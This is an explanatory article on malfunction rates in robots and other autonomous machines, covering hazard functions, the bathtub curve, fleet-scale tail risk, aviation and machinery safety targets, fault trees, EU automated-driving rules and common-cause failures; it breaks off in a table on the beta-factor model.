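# Malfunction Rates and Rare Severe Failures in Robots and Other Autonomous Machines

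## What does it mean to say that a machine malfunctions at a certain rate?

A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a machine per unit of use, such as an hour of operation, a mile of driving or a surgical procedure. Engineers call the amount of use the exposure. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the theory behind such rates began with nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who had to set profitable premiums without knowing which ship or which client they would lose. Similarly, engineers can often estimate how many hard drives, pacemakers or robots will fail tomorrow if enough of them are in service, even though nobody can predict which ones.

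The malfunction rate matters for robots and other machines that act without a person guiding each movement because they can fail without stopping. A robot arm, a driverless taxi or an insulin pump may keep operating incorrectly, whereas a broken lamp goes dark. Designers can make such failures very rare but not impossible, and even a very low rate can mean injuries every year when a very large number of machines are in use.

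### Rates and mean times

Suppose that 1,000 machines are still working at the start of their thirteenth month and that two of them fail during that month, which has 720 hours. The failure rate for the month is 2 / (1,000 × 720), or about 2.8 failures per million hours. The calculation excludes machines that broke down earlier, because only survivors can still fail. As the period shrinks from a month to an instant, the rate becomes the hazard function, h(t), which is the rate at which units that have survived to age t fail at that age. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which may change the next moment.

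Adding up the hazard from age zero to age t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and the probability that a new unit fails by age t is 1 − exp(−H(t)). If the hazard is a constant rate λ, then H(t) is simply λt and the formula becomes

P(failure by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt).

When λt is small, the probability of failure within time t is approximately λt. A machine with a rate of one failure per million hours has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing within 1,000 hours. A constant rate also implies that age makes no difference, so a unit that has run for ten years is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

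The average life under a constant rate is 1/λ. For items that people throw away when they break, engineers call this the mean time to failure; for machines that they repair, the mean time between failures. In both cases the usual estimate is total hours of operation divided by number of failures. (NIST reserves "failure rate" for items that fail only once, and speaks of a "rate of occurrence of failures" for repairable machines. Everyday usage ignores the distinction.)

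A mean time to failure describes how often machines fail at the ages at which they were observed, not how long they last. Manufacturers of disk drives have long specified mean times on the order of a million hours, or 114 years. *Disk failures in the real world*, by Schroeder and Gibson, examined replacement records for about 100,000 drives with specified mean times of 1 to 1.5 million hours and a nominal lifetime of five years. These figures are compatible because a mean time can be calculated from many drives observed briefly. If a thousand drives run for a thousand hours each and one fails, the mean time to failure is a million hours. That corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.88% a year, or a little over 4% in five years, but it contains no information about the twentieth year. In the same way, a group of young adults of whom one in a thousand dies each year has a "mean time to failure"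 of 1,000 years. Even if the drives' failure rate stayed constant forever, 63% of them would fail before reaching the mean, since 1 − exp(−1) is about 0.63.

The same arithmetic applies to a fleet in service today. The cloud storage company Backblaze publishes daily records of its hard drives, which are some of the best public evidence on how large numbers of machines fail. Doyle (2026) reported 1,498 failures in 31,553,350 drive-days in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*. That is about two failures per million hours, or a mean time between failures of nearly 58 years. None of the listed drive models has an average age of ten years or more.

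A specified rate can also be wrong. Schroeder and Gibson found that customers replaced about 3% of drives a year, more than three times the 0.88% implied by the manufacturers' figures. Part of the gap arises because customers and manufacturers define "failure" differently. Customers replaced drives that failed the customers' own tests, and one manufacturer found nothing wrong with 43% of returned drives. Even after scaling for this, the rates in most of the groups were more than double the specified ones. Manufacturers had derived their figures largely from stress tests, using assumptions about temperature, workload and handling that do not always hold in real machine rooms.

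### The bathtub curve

A constant failure rate is a convenient approximation. The failure rate of many products falls at first, stays roughly level for most of their useful life, and then climbs as parts wear, corrode and crack. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve because of its shape when plotted against age. NIST puts the early period at several weeks to a few months. The exponential formula works well during the level period.

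Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analyzed 504,624 of Backblaze's drives, of which 31,881 failed. Dividing their failure counts by the years of operation at each age gives a real bathtub:

| Age of drive | Drive-years observed | Failures | Failures per 100 drive-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 367 | 107 | 29 |
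| Days 4–30 | 24,347 | 539 | 2.2 |
| Days 31–91 | 73,664 | 860 | 1.2 |
| Day 92 to 1 year | 332,479 | 3,275 | 1.0 |
| 1–2 years | 413,511 | 5,458 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 years | 273,785 | 4,643 | 1.7 |
| 5–6 years | 140,262 | 3,224 | 2.3 |
| 6–7 years | 79,850 | 2,195 | 2.7 |
| 8–9 years | 34,432 | 632 | 1.8 |

The failure rate is high in the first three days, but only about one drive in 400 fails in that time. The bathtub curve has almost no flat section, because the rate rises slowly from the second year. The fall after year eight is weak evidence that drives become more reliable with age, since few stay in service that long, and Amer and Long warn that the effects of age, calendar time and drive model are hard to separate. Among models with substantial records, the worst has a hazard about 95 times that of the best at the same age, so a single curve for "hard drives" averages over models with very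 different failure rates.

Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compared the company's failure rates by drive age at three dates. In 2013, the annual failure rate peaked at about 14%, when drives were a little over three years old. In 2021, it peaked at about the same level, but at nearly eight years. In 2025, it peaked at 4.25%, at just over ten years. Backblaze concluded that the bathtub curve is incomplete rather than wrong, because it accounts only for age and assumes identical devices in a constant environment. Backblaze also retires many drives that still work, so it doesn't observe them wearing out.

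Ignoring wear can make a prediction much too high or much too low. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump whose hazard rises with age, following a Weibull distribution, a standard lifetime formula in which the hazard varies as a power of age. With a shape parameter of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours, about 30% of pumps fail within their first 4,000 hours. Their mean life is about 7,200 hours, and putting that mean into the constant-rate formula would predict 43%. Later, the constant-rate formula underestimates failures among the surviving pumps, because the true hazard keeps rising.

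### Weak units and burn-in

The curve falls at first because weak units fail early and leave the population, so no machine has to improve. Suppose that 99% of units are sound and fail at a constant rate of one per million hours, while 1% have a bad solder joint and fail at a constant rate of one per thousand hours. At the start, the population fails at about 11 per million hours, and the weak units account for nearly all of those failures. After 1,000 hours, almost two thirds of the weak units have failed and the population's rate is down to 4.7 per million hours. After 5,000 hours, hardly any weak units are left and the rate is 1.07.

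The handbook *Burn-In Testing* notes that a mixture of groups with different constant failure rates always has a falling failure rate overall. At any moment, the overall rate is the average of the survivors' rates. It falls at a speed equal to the variance of those rates, so the decline stops when all the survivors have the same rate. IEEE's overview *Failure Rate* attributes the early failures of real products to manufacturing defects, assembly errors and flawed materials.

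In burn-in testing, the manufacturer runs every unit for a time before shipping it and discards those that fail, so these failures happen in the factory instead of the customer's home. In the example, 1,000 hours of burn-in would cut the share of weak units from 1% to 0.37%, and 5,000 hours would cut it to less than 0.01%. But 5,000 hours is seven months, so manufacturers often speed up the process with heat or high voltage. NIST calculates that for one typical kind of chemical degradation, a part at 125°C ages 133 times as fast as at 25°C, which would shorten seven months to about a day and a half. The speedup differs for each type of failure, and heat that exposes a contaminated chip in hours may not reveal a loose screw.

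Burn-in may partly explain why Schroeder and Gibson saw almost no early failures in their records, where replacement rates rose from the first year on. Drives that failed in the factory or during installation tests probably never entered the customers' logs. Burn-in does not delay wear-out, and it uses up a little of each unit's life. It also cannot remove a flaw that every unit shares.

### One hundred thousand robots

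If 100,000 household robots each run for 1,000 hours a year, together they run for 100 million hours a year. A dangerous failure is one that can lead to harm and does not merely stop the work. If each robot has dangerous failures at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, or one per ten million hours, the fleet will have 10^8 × 10^-7 = 10 of them a year on average.

For any one owner, the chance of a dangerous failure in a year is 1 − exp(−0.0001), or about 1 in 10,000. Over ten years it is about 1 in 1,000, so an owner could reasonably never think about it. The manufacturer, however, is almost certain to see at least one dangerous failure each year, because the probability of a year without one anywhere in the fleet is exp(−10), about 1 in 22,000. If failures are independent, the fleet will have between 4 and 16 dangerous failures in about 96% of years. Counts in real fleets vary more, since failures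 often have shared causes.

A different defect can produce the same first-year figures. Suppose that 1 robot in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked brake that always fails within a few months, and that the other robots are perfect. This share of faulty units is called the fraction defective. The fleet contains ten such robots, so it has ten dangerous failures in its first year, and a buyer who picks a robot at random again faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure that year.

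In the second year, the robots with the constant rate fail ten more times, and ten more the year after. The other fleet has no more failures, because all the cracked brakes have already broken. An inspector with an X-ray machine could have found the ten cracked brakes and prevented every failure in that fleet. Inspection would not help the constant-rate fleet, because no robot in it is worse than the rest. Only a better design, better maintenance or less use would reduce its failures. NIST distinguishes a product's quality at the time of sale from its reliability, which describes how it performs over time.

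Confusing a limited number of defective units with a constant failure rate across all units leads to bad forecasts. If nine of the ten cracked brakes broke in the first year, an analyst who assumed a constant rate would predict about nine more failures in the second, when only one more is possible. According to a presentation published by the statistical software company JMP (2021), projections can be biased in this way whenever a limited number of defective units are mixed in with sound ones. Analysts can recognize this pattern by plotting the cumulative fraction of units that have failed, because the curve levels off at the fraction that are defective.

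### Malfunction, danger and harm

Most malfunctions hurt nobody. Suppose that the household robots malfunction at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, which makes 1,000 malfunctions a year across the fleet. In 99 cases out of 100, the robot detects a fault, cuts its power and stands still, which engineers call a safe state. The other ten malfunctions a year are dangerous failures, which could injure someone, such as a brake slipping and letting the arm drop. If a person is under the arm in one of those ten, the fleet injures one person a year. A manufacturer could truthfully give this robot's rate as 10^-5, 10^-7 or 10^-8 per hour, depending on whether it counted malfunctions, dangerous failures or injuries.

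The share of malfunctions that become dangerous depends heavily on whether the machine has a safe state. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply switch off, and a humanoid robot that loses power while walking may fall on someone. A rate of dangerous failures excludes harm that occurs without a malfunction, as when a robot working exactly as designed strikes a child who runs into its path.

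The rate also depends on how exposure is measured, so comparing two machines means little unless both rates use the same measure. The household robots work for 1,000 hours a year, but they may stay plugged in for all 8,760. Ten dangerous failures a year among them come to 10^-7 per working hour or 1.1 × 10^-8 per powered hour, which is nearly nine times lower for the same machines. Similarly, a driverless car with one failure per million miles has 30 failures per million hours if it averages 30 miles an hour, but 10 per million hours in traffic that moves at 10 miles an hour.

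For machines that spend most of their time on standby, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, engineers state a probability of failure on demand. They use this measure because hours on standby matter less than whether the system works when it is needed. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites a requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Converting such a figure into failures per year requires knowing how often demands occur.

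### How software can have a failure rate

The brake and the solder joint are sources of random hardware failures, which come from wear, breakage or disturbance and happen at unpredictable times. Software does not wear out, but it can contain mistakes. These are systematic faults, as are mistakes in a specification, a mechanical design or the training of a neural network. A systematic fault is present in every copy from the first day, so the fraction defective is 100%, and the fault appears whenever its trigger occurs.

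It may then seem meaningless to give software a failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concede that in one sense it is: a program either meets its specification or does not. But the world feeds a program its inputs in an order that nobody can foresee, and some of those inputs set off the fault. Suppose that each input has a probability p of doing so, and that the program receives K inputs an hour. The chance of getting through t hours without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Kt times. When p is small, the probability of at least one failure is therefore very nearly

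1 − exp(−Kpt),

which is the constant-rate formula again, with λ = Kp. A control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. To keep to 10^-7 failures per hour it may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a trillion.

Littlewood explains that a fault is "systematic" if it causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances are exactly reproduced, but it remains uncertain when those circumstances will next arise. The determinism can be hard to see in practice, since some software failures depend on what other programs on the same computer happen to be doing.

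If the randomness lies in the inputs, however, the failure rate depends on both the program and its surroundings. Littlewood points out that the reliability of an operating system can differ greatly from one site to another. The same household robot software might have a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour in tidy apartments and a far higher one in homes with glass doors and large dogs. This is why approvals for autonomous machines specify operating conditions, the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which the approval holds, and why a rate measured under one set of conditions does not carry over to another. Butler and Finelli's formula also assumes that p stays constant over time, but p can change if people start using the machine differently.

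Systematic faults can matter in a large fleet even if they very rarely cause failures. Littlewood reproduces data on nine IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. If the household robots had one such fault, nearly every home would never notice it, but the fleet, which runs for 100 million hours a year, would fail because of it about twice a year.

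Machines that run the same program can also fail together, because a date, a software update or a new kind of road sign can affect thousands of them at once. Disk drive failure rates, too, can jump for reasons unrelated to age. In one quarter of 2025, the annualized failure rate of one Toshiba model at Backblaze reached 16.95%. Backblaze linked this to routine firmware work with the manufacturer, and the rate was down to 4.14% by the next quarter.

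### Tail risk

An average may not show how harm is distributed. Suppose the 100,000 robots whose dropping arms injure one person a year also have a fault in their software update process. Each year, the fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making robots across the whole fleet move violently on the same morning, which would injure 1,000 people. The expected harm from the bad update is 1,000 × 1/1,000, or one injury a year. The expected total is now two injuries a year, and half of it is tail risk, the part of the expected harm that comes from very unlikely but very severe outcomes.

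The two halves look very different in the accident records. The slipping brakes injure someone in most years, so the manufacturer can count and study the failures and fix the brakes. The bad update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year, so there is a 99% chance that ten years of accident reports will contain no trace of it. If its true probability were 1 in 100 a year, there would still be a 90% chance of finding no trace of it in ten years of reports, but the total expected harm would be eleven injuries a year instead of two.

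## Where do targets such as one failure in a billion hours come from?

The best-known target for very rare failures comes from civil aviation. Regulators want each kind of catastrophic system failure on an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years), or 10^-9 per hour. British regulators derived this target in the Concorde era from a rough accident rate and two round-number assumptions, not from measurements of failures that rare. Makers of cars, factory machines and robots now work to similar-looking figures that often measure different things.

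### The aviation figure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explain how such targets were derived in their guidance on rule 25.1309, which governs the systems of large airplanes. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. A new aircraft should do no worse, so all its systems together should cause at most one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour.

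That total was awkward to apply, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it without analyzing every system on board and adding up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* acknowledges that the number one hundred was an arbitrary assumption. If an aircraft instead had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, it would suffer catastrophic system failures at 10^-6 per hour, the same as the starting rate for severe accidents of every kind.

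Sources also differ on the starting accident rate. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine *Vertical*, starts with roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and takes a tenth of that, or four per ten million. It still arrives at a target of one per ten million (10^-7), on the grounds that a safety objective should improve on the past. That two different accident rates lead to the same target suggests regulators were choosing a reasonable round number more than calculating one.

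The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It warns that the values are not accident-rate goals and that a calculated 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It exempts failures that any experienced person would agree will not occur, though manufacturers may not use probability calculations to show this. It can also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in combination with extremely remote operating or environmental conditions, and it considers other justified cases individually.

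According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to extend the target of 10^-9 per hour to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft have almost no accident record of their own.

How often failures occur at this rate depends on the size of the fleet. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulate 75 million hours. At 10^-9 per hour, any one failure condition has about a 7% chance of occurring in that time, which fits the FAA's description of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that is not expected to occur in the whole life of all airplanes of a type. But if all hundred conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, there would be about seven or eight catastrophic failures across the fleet. For the 100,000 household robots, a hundred dangerous failure conditions at 10^-9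 each would add up to 10^-7 per hour, the rate that gave ten dangerous failures a year.

### Severity against probability

Only the worst failures have to meet 10^-9. The FAA sorts failure conditions by their effects and allows the milder ones to happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | FAA's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10^-3 | Probable |
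| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10^-5 | Remote |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10^-7 | Extremely remote |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10^-9 | Extremely improbable |

Each step up in severity requires a hundredfold drop in probability. If each step were also a hundred times as harmful, a failure condition at its probability limit would add the same expected harm in every class. But the scale stops at "catastrophic", which the FAA defines as two or more deaths, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 400.

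Averaging risk over a whole flight can understate a danger that exists only at landing. Suppose an automatic landing system has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing catastrophically on each landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that would be 10^-9 per hour and would seem to meet the limit. The FAA does not allow this averaging for failures tied to one phase of flight. It has manufacturers divide the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit.

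### Integrity levels for other machines

Outside aviation, the most influential standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electronic safety systems in general. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Machine builders more often use ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has five performance levels (PLs), from a to e. Both attach a range of dangerous failures per hour to each level:

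| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 to 10^-4 | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-6 | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10^-7 to 10^-6 | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10^-8 to 10^-7 | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10^-9 to 10^-8 | SIL 4 | – |

For systems that act only rarely, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand instead. This probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at SIL 4. The Sizewell B requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

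These levels apply to a single safety function, such as "stop the arm when the gate opens", not to the whole machine. A robot with ten safety functions, each failing at a rate of 5 × 10^-7 per hour, has a combined failure rate of 5 × 10^-6 per hour, even though each function meets PL d.

Designers choose the level by judging the risk the function must control. Under ISO 13849, they ask whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether a person could avoid it. If the injury would be serious and people are often exposed, the function needs PL d when they could get out of the way and PL e when they could hardly do so. As in aviation, worse harm calls for a lower failure rate, but the scale is coarser and based on judgment instead of accident counts.

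Car makers follow ISO 26262, which has its own automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could keep control. At level D, which might apply to a steering system that turns the wheels by itself, random hardware failures should violate a given safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, or 10^-8 per hour. For levels B and C, the figure is 10^-7. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year each would have up to four violations of a level D goal annually. A driverless car has nobody to keep control after a failure, which removes one of the usual reasons for assigning a lower level.

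### Dividing a target among parts

A designer who has a target for a safety function must still decide how reliable each part has to be. The usual tool is a fault tree, which starts from the unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it.

Take a factory robot that must stop when a person walks up to it, which engineers call a protective stop. A laser scanner watches the floor, a safety controller reads the scanner, and a contactor, a heavy-duty switch, cuts power to the motors. The risk assessment calls for PL d, so dangerous failures must stay below 10^-6 per hour. To leave a margin, the designer aims for 2 × 10^-7 and divides it among three branches. Any one of them can defeat the stop by itself, so they meet in an "OR" gate and their rates add up. The failure rates here are invented but plausible:

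| Branch of the tree | Share of the target, per hour | Predicted rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner misses the person | 1 × 10^-7 | 1 × 10^-7 |
| Controller does not order a stop | 5 × 10^-8 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| Power stays on, with one contactor | 5 × 10^-8 | 1 × 10^-6 |
| Power stays on, with two contactors in series | 5 × 10^-8 | 1 × 10^-9 |

A single contactor that welds shut once in a million hours exceeds its share twentyfold. With two in series, the power stays on only if both have welded, so an "AND" gate joins the two failures and their probabilities multiply. Suppose a technician tests both contactors every 1,000 hours and replaces any that have failed. By the end of that period, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having welded, and the chance that both have is one in a million. Spread over 1,000 hours, that is 10^-9 per hour. The total for the protective stop is now about 1.5 × 10^-7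 per hour, which meets the target.

The test interval matters because the first contactor to weld can go unnoticed until the next test. For hidden failures like this in aircraft, one approach the FAA accepts is to keep the same product, the failure rate times how long the failure can go unnoticed, at or below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two contactors' failure probabilities also assumes that they fail independently. If 5% of contactor failures affected both at once, those alone would use up the branch's entire share of 5 × 10^-8.

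If 100,000 robots had this protective stop and each ran for 1,000 hours a year, the stop would fail about 15 times a year across the fleet. Each failure could injure someone only if a person approached the robot before anyone noticed the failure.

### Why the numbers stop at hardware

The fault tree has no branch for a mistake in the controller's program. A manufacturer can test thousands of identical contactors, count how many weld shut and put the result into the tree. But a programming mistake is a systematic fault, so its failure rate depends on how often its trigger occurs, which the designer usually doesn't know. A designer who knew of the fault should fix it rather than estimate its rate.

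The FAA therefore applies its probability values only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". For mistakes in requirements, design and software, it relies on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. Manufacturers used to catch such errors by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA still considers this suitable for simple systems. A complex system has too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers must follow development practices that become stricter as the possible consequences become worse.

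A standard called DO-178 sets out the usual practices for aircraft software. At its highest level, developers must trace the requirements through to the code and the tests, and must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508 likewise lists recommended techniques for writing and checking software at each SIL. "SIL 3 software" therefore means software developed with the practices for SIL 3, not that anyone has observed it failing less than once in ten million hours. Confirming that rate would take an enormous amount of testing.

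Stricter practices plausibly leave fewer faults, but no accepted formula converts a list of practices into failures per hour. A robot whose hardware meets 10^-7 per hour may still fail more often than that because of its software. The calculated rates also leave out human mistakes. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews or maintenance workers, so it judges whether people could reasonably be expected to notice a problem and respond correctly in time.

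A third source of harm involves no malfunction. A driverless car's camera may work as specified and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Car makers deal with such "functional insufficiencies" under a separate standard, ISO 21448. They can be gaps in the specification, such as a traffic situation no designer thought of, or limits of the equipment, such as a sensor that works poorly in fog. ISO 21448 sets no universal failure rate, so manufacturers must define and justify what counts as safe enough.

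### The EU rules for automated driving

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles cover both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer to show that its automated driving system is free of "unreasonable risk". The regulation defines risk as unreasonable if, within the system's operating conditions, the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

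The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology, where such information is available. A footnote to point 7.1.1 of Annex II gives an indicative criterion of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, that "could be considered" for bringing these systems to market.

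At an average of 30 miles per hour, one death in 10 million hours is one death in 300 million miles. For a robotaxi that averages 15 miles per hour in city traffic, it is one in 150 million miles, and for a truck at a steady 60, one in 600 million. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis that each operate 4,000 hours a year would total 40 million hours, so the expected number of deaths would be four a year.

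Aviation's figure of 10^-9 is a hundred times lower than the EU's figure for driverless cars, but the two can't be compared directly because they cover different things. The aviation figure applies to one failure condition out of an assumed hundred, and it leaves out accidents that do not come from aircraft systems. The EU figure counts deaths, whatever their technical cause, across everything the vehicle does. The 10^-8 in ISO 26262 counts hardware failures that violate one safety goal, and many of those failures would hurt nobody.

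The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published voluntary guidance on meeting the rules. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the footnote is only an example. A manufacturer may instead count deaths per kilometer or per trip, or use injuries, collisions or impact energy. It should compare its vehicle with a similar service, such as a robotaxi with a taxi or a driverless shuttle with a bus. If suitable data do not exist, it may propose an argument based on expert judgment.

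The guidance also explains that average accident figures can mislead because they do not separate competent, careful drivers from everyone else, and people involved in fatal crashes are not representative of careful drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could allow for this by setting a more ambitious threshold, and that it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time.

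As evidence that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies is acceptable, the guidance describes three approaches, which manufacturers may combine:

- **Weighted simulation.** The manufacturer simulates many variations of ordinary and critical traffic scenarios, including the limits of its sensors, and weights the results by how often each scenario occurs on real roads. The answer is only as good as the scenarios, the weights and the sensor models.
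- **Replay of recorded trips.** The manufacturer runs a particular version of its software against complete logs of earlier test drives, estimates how many collisions there would have been and how severe, and compares the result with human drivers. Near misses found this way become new scenarios for simulation.
- **Road testing with a divided target.** The manufacturer splits a very rare failure into several more common ones that would have to coincide, and measures each of them on the road.

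The third approach applies the fault tree's AND gate to perception. Suppose that a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both miss the person, and that each sensor misses once in 3,000 encounters. If the misses are statistically independent, both sensors miss together once in nine million encounters. Testers can check a rate of 1 in 3,000 with tens of thousands of encounters, whereas checking the combined rate directly would take tens of millions. This method works only if the misses are independent, which the manufacturer has to establish from the system's design. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining such numbers with qualitative arguments in any case.

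The authority that approves the vehicle reviews the documentation, audits the manufacturer's safety management and runs spot checks and tests on tracks and roads, but it does not have to confirm a death rate by observation. The manufacturer proposes the comparison, the measure, the threshold and the method, so two robotaxi companies could gain approval against different standards of safety. The rules partly make up for this by requiring manufacturers, after approval, to report safety-critical occurrences without delay and to report on performance every year.

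In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules but left Annex II and its footnote unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The EU had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the European Commission now considers it appropriate to lift that limit, starting with valet parking.

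For automated parking, the Commission limits the car to 30 km/h and requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, rather than setting an acceptable death rate. An absolute rule is easier to state for a slow car in a parking garage because the car can nearly always stop. The rule gives testers clear grounds for failing a system, but passing the tests does not show how often the system would break the rule over millions of parking trips.

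### Industrial and household robots

Stopping is also the main protection around industrial robots. The central standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools, fences and sensors. The previous edition, from 2011, generally required each of a robot's safety functions to meet PL d and to be built so that no single fault could disable it. The new edition, published in 2025, sets more detailed requirements for individual functions and includes the rules for people and robots that share a workspace, which ISO had previously published separately.

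PL d allows up to 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour, a thousand times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The limit is higher partly because a failed protective stop usually endangers only one or two people, and only if they are within reach at the time, whereas a catastrophic failure in flight can kill everyone on board. A robot arm also has a good safe state. When its power goes off, spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints and hold the arm in place. A broken wire, a crashed computer or a dead power supply therefore tends to put the arm in its safe state, so the designer can leave many such failures out of the dangerous branches of the fault tree.

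This reasoning fails for a humanoid that has to keep its balance, because cutting the power stops the small corrections its motors constantly make. A simple model of the robot is a stiff pole with a mass of 60 kilograms concentrated one meter above the ground. If it loses power while leaning by one degree, it hits the floor about 1.7 seconds later, with its center of mass moving at 4.4 meters per second and carrying about 590 joules of energy. A real humanoid may crumple at the knees instead, but it still falls on whatever is beside it. Locking the joints helps only if the robot is standing still with its weight over its feet, since in the middle of a step it would topple with its joints locked.

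A humanoid's fault tree therefore has many more dangerous branches. Suppose that a humanoid has 12 leg motors and that each one's drive electronics fail once in a million hours. On an arm bolted to the floor, these failures would only stop the work. If any one of them makes the humanoid fall, the drive electronics alone cause 1.2 × 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, which is 12 times the upper limit of PL d. Failures of the battery, computer or balance sensors would add to this rate.

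A humanoid can still reach a safe state, but only under its own control, for instance by crouching, sitting or lying down before the power goes off. Machinery standards already distinguish between an emergency stop that cuts power at once and one that first brings the machine to a controlled halt, and a balancing robot generally needs the second kind. Its balance system must therefore keep working for a few seconds after something else has failed.

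Driverless cars have a milder version of this problem. The EU rules call the car's safe state the minimal risk condition, a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Except after severe failures, the car should brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared to reach it. Braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes about three and a half seconds and 24 meters, and the steering and brakes have to work throughout. But once the car has stopped, it stays upright without its computer's help.

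ISO is still preparing a dedicated standard for balancing robots. In June 2026, it listed ISO/CD 25785-1 as a committee draft under consultation, with at least one wider international ballot still required before publication. The draft covers legged, wheeled and other robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into workplaces.

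The draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. For robots in homes and other non-industrial places, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable robots that assist movement, and robots that carry people. Its revision covers service robots in general. A humanoid that unloads trucks in a warehouse would thus come under a different standard from an identical one that unloads a dishwasher in a home, although both would fall in the same way if they lost power.

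## Why do failures that should be independent happen together?

The cheapest way to get a very low failure rate is often to add a second ordinary part rather than buy one excellent part. In the factory robot's protective stop, adding a second contactor cut the branch's predicted failure rate a thousandfold, but that prediction assumes the two contactors fail independently. A power surge can weld both at once, and a technician who misreads the manual may install both wrongly. When several parts or machines fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures can cancel most of the benefit of a backup within a machine, and they can cause as many accidents across a fleet in one day as would normally happen over many years.

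### Two channels in one machine

Suppose a robot has two separate channels for stopping its arm, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order when needed. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both are out of order is 1 in 1,000,000.

The usual correction for shared causes is the beta-factor model. It splits each channel's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part βλ that disables both channels together. Applied to the two stopping channels, the same split gives

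P(both failed) ≈ β × 10^-3 + ((1 − β) × 10^-3)^2.

If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 5 × 10^-5 and the second is about 9 × 10^-7. The pair is then about fifty times more likely to fail than the independent calculation predicts, and almost all of the risk comes from the first term. A third channel barely helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two channels failed | All of three channels failed |
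|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-9 |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-5 |
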